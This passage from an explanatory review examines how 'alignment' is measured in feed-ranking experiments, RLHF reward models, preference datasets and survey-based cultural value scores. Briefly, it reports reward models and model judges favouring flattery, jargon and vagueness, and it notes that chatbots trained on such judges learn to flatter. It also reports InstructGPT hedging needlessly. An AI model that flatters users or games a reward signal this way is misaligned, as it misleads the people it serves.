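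The researchers preferred the final version because its results matched their expectations. They thought that every behaviour except opting out of notifications should raise the probability of value above the starting point of 0.5, some more than others. This is a legitimate check, but it can't show that the expectations were right. Their paper begins with the example of someone who replies in anger, yet the model estimates a 93 per cent chance of value when a user replies. It would correct for angry replies only if the people who sent them also tended to press "See less often", and someone who enjoys an argument may not. The estimates also depend on a rough assumption that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter had sent at random for comparison.

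Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that much remains to be checked. They decline to report engagement figures, arguing that engagement can't validate a measure designed to differ from it. They suggest other evidence, such as whether the measure predicts what users say they value in surveys, and whether more people complain or leave after a platform adopts it. They also recommend research into why people press each button. Some Twitter users, for instance, "favourited" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation politely, so favourites would have been a poor anchor.

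### Ranking by what users say they want

A more direct approach is to ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this in the 2023 audit. For each participant, they took the roughly twenty tweets she had rated and picked the ten she most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter had selected.

But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side. The new selection contained less hostility towards the reader's own political group and about the same amount towards the opposing group. It matched what each user wanted better than selection by engagement did, but it may have been no better for relations between the groups. The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, so it might have missed civil tweets from the opposing group that users would have welcomed. When the researchers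 broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's rank depends on the weighted total. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5. A post about volunteers after a flood that scores 5 for caring gets 5 points, while a boast about a promotion that scores 6 for achievement gets −3.

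In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked the version with more of that value in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. This is the expected rate if they knew the answer about half the time and guessed otherwise. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves and then tried to identify the feed that used them. They succeeded in 63.4 per cent of trials, the expected rate if they knew the answer about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. People who had adjusted a single value did better than those who had adjusted several.

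These values are the users' own, which is unusual among studies that claim value alignment. But the study shows only that people can often tell that their choices affected the feed, which is much more modest than the title suggests. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe this as a necessary condition for a feed to reflect what users asked for. They did not test whether anyone was better off with the new feed or kept using it.

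A post can also express a value without serving it. Someone who cares about her family may not want to read about caring, and reading twenty posts about it could take up time she would have spent calling her mother. The weights people chose tended to match the values they reported in a questionnaire, but the average correlation was only 0.39, so what people value and what they want to see on X seem to be related but different.

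Any fixed list of values will also leave out something that matters to somebody. *Alexandria* (2025) let 257 people rerank their feeds for ten minutes, using either a single set of six to 32 values or a library that combined six sets. It then asked which values they had looked for and not found. In earlier interviews, users had preferred the full library.

### Ranking by what is good for society

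Other researchers have changed people's live feeds to improve relations between political groups. Users don't choose the values in these experiments, and the main outcome is one the researchers consider good for society.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes such an experiment, run on X during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, added extra ones to other participants' feeds, and left the control groups' feeds unchanged. In all,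 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, but the opposite results from the two halves of the experiment make chance a less likely explanation. Reducing hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, though this effect had gone by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, shares or likes.

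The eight warning signs came from earlier research on threats to democracy, so the ranking reflects a view about what a democracy needs. Many users may share that view, but nobody asked them whether they wanted it applied to their feeds. Three quarters said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. This helps the experiment because people who don't notice a change are less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want. But a platform could also change feeds for much worse ends without most users noticing.

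The largest test so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It covered Facebook, Reddit and X, lasted six months and included 9,386 people. The researchers chose two of the new ranking methods themselves and three through a competition:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
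- One replaced political posts with others that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise.

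The effect is tiny for any one person, but a platform could apply it to everybody indefinitely. It might also be larger in practice, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what people chose to post. The gap shrank partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party, which isn't obviously a gain. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

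The experiment also measured user experience, using an index of four questions about people's recent experiences on social media. The new feeds lowered this index by 0.038 standard deviations. Like the benefit, this decline is very small, but the evidence for it is statistically stronger. Adding news reduced hostility the most (0.044) but also lowered user experience the most (0.068). Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced hostility almost as much (0.042) without a significant fall in user experience, so it looks like the better choice if both results hold up.

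The commercial results were mixed. Across the five methods, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues point out that we therefore can't assume every platform has reached the point where it can benefit society only by losing business. Methods that slightly reduced political hostility across the whole experiment also slightly increased the time people spent on X. If X reported only the extra minutes, readers would not learn that participants had, on average, become a little less hostile and enjoyed social media a little less.

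## Language models: alignment as winning preference comparisons

Social media platforms mostly infer what people value from their clicks, but chatbot developers can ask people directly. They usually show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They often describe a model trained on such choices as aligned with human preferences. The usual evidence is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters pick the model's answer over a rival's.

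### From choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that became standard. The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and produced InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then used its scores to tune the language model by trial and error.

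The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. If they are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 prefer A. The best fit gives A a probability of 0.6, so

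r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The data determine only the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 10.41 and 10 fit the choices just as well as 0.41 and 0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also discusses this known limitation. A reward therefore shows how an answer compares with the alternatives, but not whether it is good. If both answers give dangerous medical advice, the less dangerous one still gets the higher reward.

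### The 40 raters who preferred the other answer

A system that simply maximises reward will always give answer A, because A has the higher reward. It would do the same whether 51 or 99 raters had preferred A. The 40 who preferred B made the gap in reward smaller, but they don't change the system's answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove this for any system that maximises reward without restriction.

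In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, partly because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible behaviour under this penalty as

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability of giving the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. If β is 1, the tuned model gives A 60 per cent of the time, which happens to match the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. But if the starting model gave A only 10 per cent of the time and β is 1, the tuned model gives A just 14 per cent of the time, although most raters preferred it. How often the minority's answer appears thus depends on an engineering setting and on the model's habits before anyone rated it. Xiao and colleagues propose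 a different penalty that would make the system's answers match the raters' split.

Matching the split isn't always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model shouldn't assert a misconception half the time just because half of all people believe it. If A corrects a misconception and B repeats it, the 40 raters who prefer B are wrong and the system should ignore them. If A and B are two ways of consoling a grieving friend, the 40 deserve a suitable answer as much as the 60 do. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, because the votes are 60 to 40 in both.

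Votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose 90 of 100 raters slightly prefer a curry recipe with peanuts and the other ten are allergic to them. The fitted reward is higher for the peanut recipe by ln(90/10), about 2.2, a much larger gap than before. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reports simulations in which ordinary preference learning gave nearly the same result as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each voter's ranking. The paper proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. Developers could treat a wide range as a sign that raters may be judging by different standards.

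Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best behaviour so that the gap in reward depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln(P(A) / P₀(A)) − β ln(P(B) / P₀(B))

Developers can then train the language model directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. This is much easier to run, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises. But it uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it gives no additional reason to think the resulting model follows anyone's values.

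### What InstructGPT's win rate measured

In 85 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3. When GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt, which one researcher came up with in an hour, the figure fell to 71 per cent. On the Bradley-Terry scale these win rates correspond to gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the better prompt closed about half of the gap without further training. A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the system, so a paper can report a high win rate by choosing a weak opponent.

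Alignment in this sense also depends on the raters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model mostly followed the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers themselves, who wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, so the labellers had to guess what a stranger wanted. For most of the project, the company picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the employees' contacts.

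The labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data seldom show where labellers disagreed. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. This is some evidence that the result holds beyond the original group, but these contractors came from the same agencies.

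A model can learn something different from what its labellers were told to reward. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that nobody could accurately predict this, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Humility is reasonable to value in an assistant, but the model seems to have learned to sound uncertain even when the answer was obvious.

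### Helpful, honest and harmless

Ouyang and colleagues counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic had proposed in 2021. The formula has since become a default, and Smart and colleagues found many papers that adopted it as a principle or used the dataset built around it. They say that researchers rarely question whether such datasets embody the values they are said to represent.

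In the InstructGPT study, the researchers narrowed both honesty and harmlessness to measure them. Honesty means saying what you believe, but they could not tell what the model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true. For harmlessness, they first asked labellers whether each answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone might use the answer. They then asked labellers to check for specific faults, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group.

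For harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers explain that the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about, and that training the model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions. The reward model therefore learned a different ranking of values from the researchers' own.

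InstructGPT's results on narrower tests are more informative about values than its 85 per cent win rate, which doesn't show how mixed those results were. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

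### What preference datasets reward

Developers often combine comparisons from several sources. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven widely used datasets to find out which kinds of answers were preferred. An algorithm looked for consistent differences between the paired answers, and a language model described each difference in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. They left out questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

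| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public website) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
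| Reddit (users' votes on comments) | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A model trained on LMArena would learn that refusing is one of the worst responses it can give, while one trained on HH-RLHF would learn to refuse violent requests. The developers of both models could truthfully say they had aligned them with human preferences. Mixing the two datasets would give the reward model contradictory training signals. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety on a standard test improved by 37 per cent, with no loss of general performance.

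These correlations don't prove that raters chose an answer because of a given feature, but the explanations some raters gave for their choices in the Community Alignment data are some evidence that they did. In 60 per cent of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature the algorithm had found in that pair, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random from those it had not found there.

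The result on sustainability shows how hard it is to infer a value from such a preference. These raters may care little about the environment, or they may care a great deal but had asked about something else and didn't want a lecture. The comparisons fit both explanations. They also contain no information about anything on which the paired answers never differ. If every answer in a dataset takes a secular view, for example, raters cannot show that they would prefer a religious one.

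A reward model can also exaggerate what raters like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. To add jargon, for example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs.

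The reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5 per cent of the time, but people usually preferred it too, so the scores reflected a real preference rather than an error. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features, the strength of a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

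The models probably learned these habits from small imbalances in their training data. For example, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. A reward model could learn this tendency as a general rule, although the answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons.

Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because when three people are almost indifferent between two answers, their majority is close to random and no model could predict it reliably. The models' consistent preference for jargon and vagueness is more worrying than this rate. Further training on pairs in which the inflated answer lost reduced the disagreement to 32.5 per cent, while the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. So a good score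 on that test doesn't rule out these biases.

### Replacing the raters with models

Human raters are slow and expensive, and some researchers consider them unreliable. Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which language models supply the comparisons for training, the judgements for testing, or both. In some of the studies they reviewed, researchers consulted no people when deciding what the system should value.

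Hegemann and colleagues note that a model judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first and on how wordy the answers are. Researchers can correct for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting only consistent verdicts. Other biases are harder to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and found that they chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may flatter less and reward flattery less, but researchers who rely on one need to check.

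Suppose two chatbots differ only in that one tells users how insightful their questions are, and people prefer each equally often. A judge that picks the flattering chatbot 80 per cent of the time gives it an 80 per cent win rate. If the developers also use that judge to train the chatbot, the chatbot will learn to flatter more, and its win rate will rise for a reason unrelated to what people want.

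A judge's average rate of agreement with people may not reveal a bias toward flattery. A judge could agree with a typical labeller 73 per cent of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, and still be worse than another person. When people's disagreements are random, they largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a judge's bias toward flattery pushes every total in the same direction. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for the pairs in which one answer is longer, vaguer or more flattering.

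### From preferences to values

Even perfect knowledge of which answers people prefer would leave the question of whether it amounts to knowing their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the usual view "preferentist" and criticise it at length. For language models, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A rater's choice between two answers shows what the rater prefers.
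2. The preference represents what the rater values.
3. One number per answer captures such preferences, and goes on doing so in new situations.
4. Combining the raters' preferences gives the values that the system should follow.

Choices are an imperfect guide to preferences because any two answers differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that she liked the small classes, not that she prefers names early in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

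Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons people might have for a choice, such as privacy in a moral dilemma, and limited the preference model to a small set of them. Participants could also see what the model had inferred from their choices and correct it in words. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, restricting the reasons made predictions of new choices more accurate. The corrections could improve them further, apparently because people know things about their reasons that their choices don't reveal.

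Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object most directly to the step from preferences to values. A preference only ranks two options, whereas people use the content of values such as honesty, beauty or health to work out what they prefer in unfamiliar cases. A system that has learned only the rankings may go wrong in such cases, as the teacher's assistant did when it refused a student's request for more time.

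Scoring each answer with one number assumes that people can always weigh their values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 in one country would be enough to make her prefer it, and it isn't. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this inability to compare, because equal rewards mean indifference and unequal rewards mean that one option is better.

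A person's preferences can also change when she learns something new, or when she adapts to bad circumstances and stops wanting what she can't have. A system that serves her current preferences may influence her later ones. It isn't obvious which of her past, present or future preferences should count as the target.

The case for combining preferences has a respectable theorem behind it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everyone chooses consistently under risk, the decision-maker does too, and the decision-maker prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of theirs:

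U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the theorem most naturally concerns how good outcomes are for each person, while raters usually answer a different question, such as which reply follows the instructions better. Adding up those answers need not produce the best outcome for anyone. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but their answers don't account for the writers' rights. In another, most raters miss certain antisemitic tropes, so the majority vote labels them harmless. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar worry and suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text affects that group most.

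There are two good replies to these objections. The first is to give up the claim that preferences are values and treat them as evidence about values, as a doctor treats symptoms as evidence of an illness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They say that raters who judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful supply data from which a machine can learn an approximation of those standards. They also accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration for another.

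This reply defends the method but not the usual way of reporting it. If a win rate is only evidence about honesty, researchers need to check it against something else, such as whether the answers are true. The findings on jargon and flattery show that win rates can be wrong in a consistent direction.

The other reply is that written principles can guide the comparisons. Researchers can define honesty, for example, and ask which answer is more honest rather than which is better. They then know what the choice is meant to measure, and can tell raters to ignore length and formatting. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) describes a method for working backwards, compressing an existing set of choices into a short list of principles. The list may expose biases that the annotators would not defend and few developers would want to publish as values, such as a preference for longer answers.

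Using principles answers the objection that a bare ranking contains no reasons, but leaves open whose principles to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should agree on standards suited to each system's role. A general assistant would then follow standards for good assistance rather than the sum of its users' wishes. In practice, companies write most sets of principles themselves.

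### Claude's constitution as a published target

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the document moves away from training the model to follow a simple list of principles. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to produce training data, including conversations and rankings of possible responses. The written values therefore shape the comparisons, as the second reply recommends.

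When the target is published, readers can object to a value in it or find behaviour that contradicts it, which they can't do when the target exists only as the numbers inside a reward model. In the preface, which the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* reprints, Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the document. The company promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A list of failures is more useful than a win rate, although Anthropic still decides what to test and how to interpret its own text.

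A win rate would be poor evidence that Claude meets its constitution, and a model that follows the constitution more closely could even score lower. If the constitution requires a refusal in some situation, a model that refused would probably lose votes on LMArena, where voters tend to punish refusals heavily. A better test would start from situations in which following the constitution and pleasing the user require different answers. Several people from outside the company would write down what the constitution requires before they saw any responses. If they couldn't agree, the constitution would set no clear standard for that situation, so the model could neither pass nor fail.

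The test would also need a comparison with a similar model that had not been trained on the constitution, since good behaviour might come from some other part of the training. The judge should not be Claude, because Claude helped produce the rankings it learned from. If it had misread a passage of the constitution then, it would probably repeat the mistake when marking the test.

A model that passed would be doing what Anthropic intends, which would be a substantial achievement that the public could check. But passing would not show that those intentions match what users or anyone else values, and buyers may confuse the two. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional method was value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

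## Language models: alignment as matching a profile of human values

Researchers can also ask a language model the questions that social scientists ask people, and call it aligned with a group if it answers as the group does. This measure and a win rate can give opposite results. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched American public opinion less well than its earlier models, although the training was meant to bring them closer to what people want.

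### Questionnaires and opinion polls

Many of these comparisons use Schwartz's theory of basic values. Its original version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Some are compatible and others conflict. For example, someone who seeks power over others often has to compromise on universalism, which is concern for everybody's welfare.

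*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures these priorities with 40 short descriptions of people. One describes a woman who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their score for each value. If a respondent averages 4 on all items and 2.5 on the items about power, her score for power is −1.5. The ten scores form a profile of relative priorities, which researchers can correlate with a model's.

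Opinion polls cover more specific matters. Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. They recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each option, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups. The answers of all 60 groups were closer to those of the whole public than any model's were.

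*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The paper tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

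The models in both studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), for example, put questions from the European Social Survey to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each.

### Measuring the distance

OpinionQA's score uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers that must move multiplied by how many options they move. For a question with N options in order,

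alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

and the final score is the average over all questions. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options, "a great deal". A model that always picks the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always picks the last, "not at all", is three steps away and scores 0. GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options and would give both models the same score.

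Other studies compare only averages. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that alternates between 5 and 6 has the same average but never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for nearly all countries were close to the middle of most scales, so a country whose own average is near the middle will seem well represented when only averages are compared.

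How researchers collect answers matters as much as the formula. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and measured the average squared difference from each country's mean answers. When a Mistral model gave its reasoning first and Libovický sampled many answers, the model's difference from the United States was 0.022, about the same as the difference between two Western countries. When Libovický used only the model's most probable response, the difference rose to 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran.

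### A coin toss that matches the public

If a yes-or-no question divides a population evenly, a coin toss matches its answers perfectly. A citizen who has thought about the question and always says yes does much worse. By OpinionQA's formula, the scores are:

| | Public splits 50–50 | Public splits 80–20 for yes |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Always says yes | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The coin does not express a value, because it would score just as well on any other evenly divided question, whether about abortion or parking, and another flip a minute later might give the same person the opposite answer.

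If the aim is to predict a poll, the score can reasonably be defended as a measure of how well a model represents a public, since a divided public has no single view for the model to hold. But matching the answers to each question separately is not enough to represent the public. Suppose half the population wants religion to have a larger role in society and thinks that mothers of young children should stay at home, while the other half rejects both views. Two coin tosses would match the answers to each question exactly, but half of the simulated respondents would accept one view and reject the other, which nobody in the population does.

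Libovický proposed a measure that detects this kind of failure by comparing how answers to different questions correlate. On this measure, the distance between national populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model that had closely matched Americans' average answers was 1.62 away from Americans. Its answers to different questions correlated more strongly than people's do, which is the opposite of the coin's fault.

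*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey, such as whether the respondent had health insurance. The models tended to favour or avoid whichever option was labelled A. After the paper averaged over different orders of the options, models without instruction training spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more. GPT-4 matched the census most closely, but even its answers were nearer to the American population's than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

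Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then reanalyzed OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Models generally seemed most aligned with the groups whose answers were most evenly divided, as would a model that answered at random. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models trained only on internet text best matched people with low incomes and political moderates, whose answers were among the most evenly divided in the survey. They had also reported that all the models poorly matched widowed people and the over-65s, whose answers were among the least evenly divided. The apparent bias in the models may therefore have come largely from differences between the groups. Newer models may respond more to a question's content, which researchers can easily check by reporting the score for random answers beside the model's.

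### Whether the scores survive a change of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind "cultural alignment" scores: that the scores stay the same when only the format changes, that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular culture. They used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set them to give their most probable answers, and averaged three runs.

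To test the first assumption, they took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, so reversing a list could move a model's answers further than a typical country's answers lie from the international average.

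They also tested models in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into 600 pairs with opposite cultural leanings, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged them. The researchers varied whether a model compared the letters or rated them separately, whether it had to give reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether it judged as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and 14 of the 24 tests found a statistically significant shift in the models' preferences. Some of the shifts may be reasonable, since a manager and a coach could want different things from a letter, but a cultural preference that depends on the number of points on the scale is harder to defend.

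The second assumption failed for people as well as models. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the results were close to chance for both human and model answers. This is a reason not to judge any culture from a few questions.

On the third assumption, when models were told to answer as people from a given country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance may arise because the researchers compared single sets of model answers with national averages, and an individual citizen's answers could also be far from her country's average.

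Stereotyping may be another cause. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 per cent, while about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen that answer. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent, while 42.1 per cent of Russians had chosen it.

Khan and colleagues also showed that adding a single answer option can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan's team also found unequal preferences using a four-point scale without a midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. This undermines the claim that the model has a fixed ranking of nationalities. It doesn't prove that the model would treat them equally, because "no preference"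 is also the tactful answer and some decisions have no neutral option. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a figure on the noise. They asked 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of cultural values, and calculated for each model and question

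noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / (spread between models)

If a model's answers vary by 0.5 between runs and 1.0 between wordings, and the models differ from one another by 1.2, the ratio of noise to difference is 1.5 to 1.2, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences researchers want to interpret. This happened in 49 of the 117 cases where the ratio could be calculated (42 per cent), and on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o.

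That figure probably overstates the noise, because adding the two spreads treats them as if they always acted in the same direction. The ratio also rises when models agree with one another, even if each answers consistently. The map is more informative. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between actual countries, but moved another by at most 0.11. All ten models that could be placed were in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be. The general Western lean therefore held up even though many models' exact positions did not.

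Even consistent answers can be misleading. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree with statements of a trait usually disagree with statements of its opposite, and the correlations between the two ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. A model that agrees with both will look very consistent on a questionnaire that never includes the opposite statements. *GYROval* also cites work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that models can reproduce the human structure of Schwartz's values under certain prompts, so the problem may not occur with every prompt.

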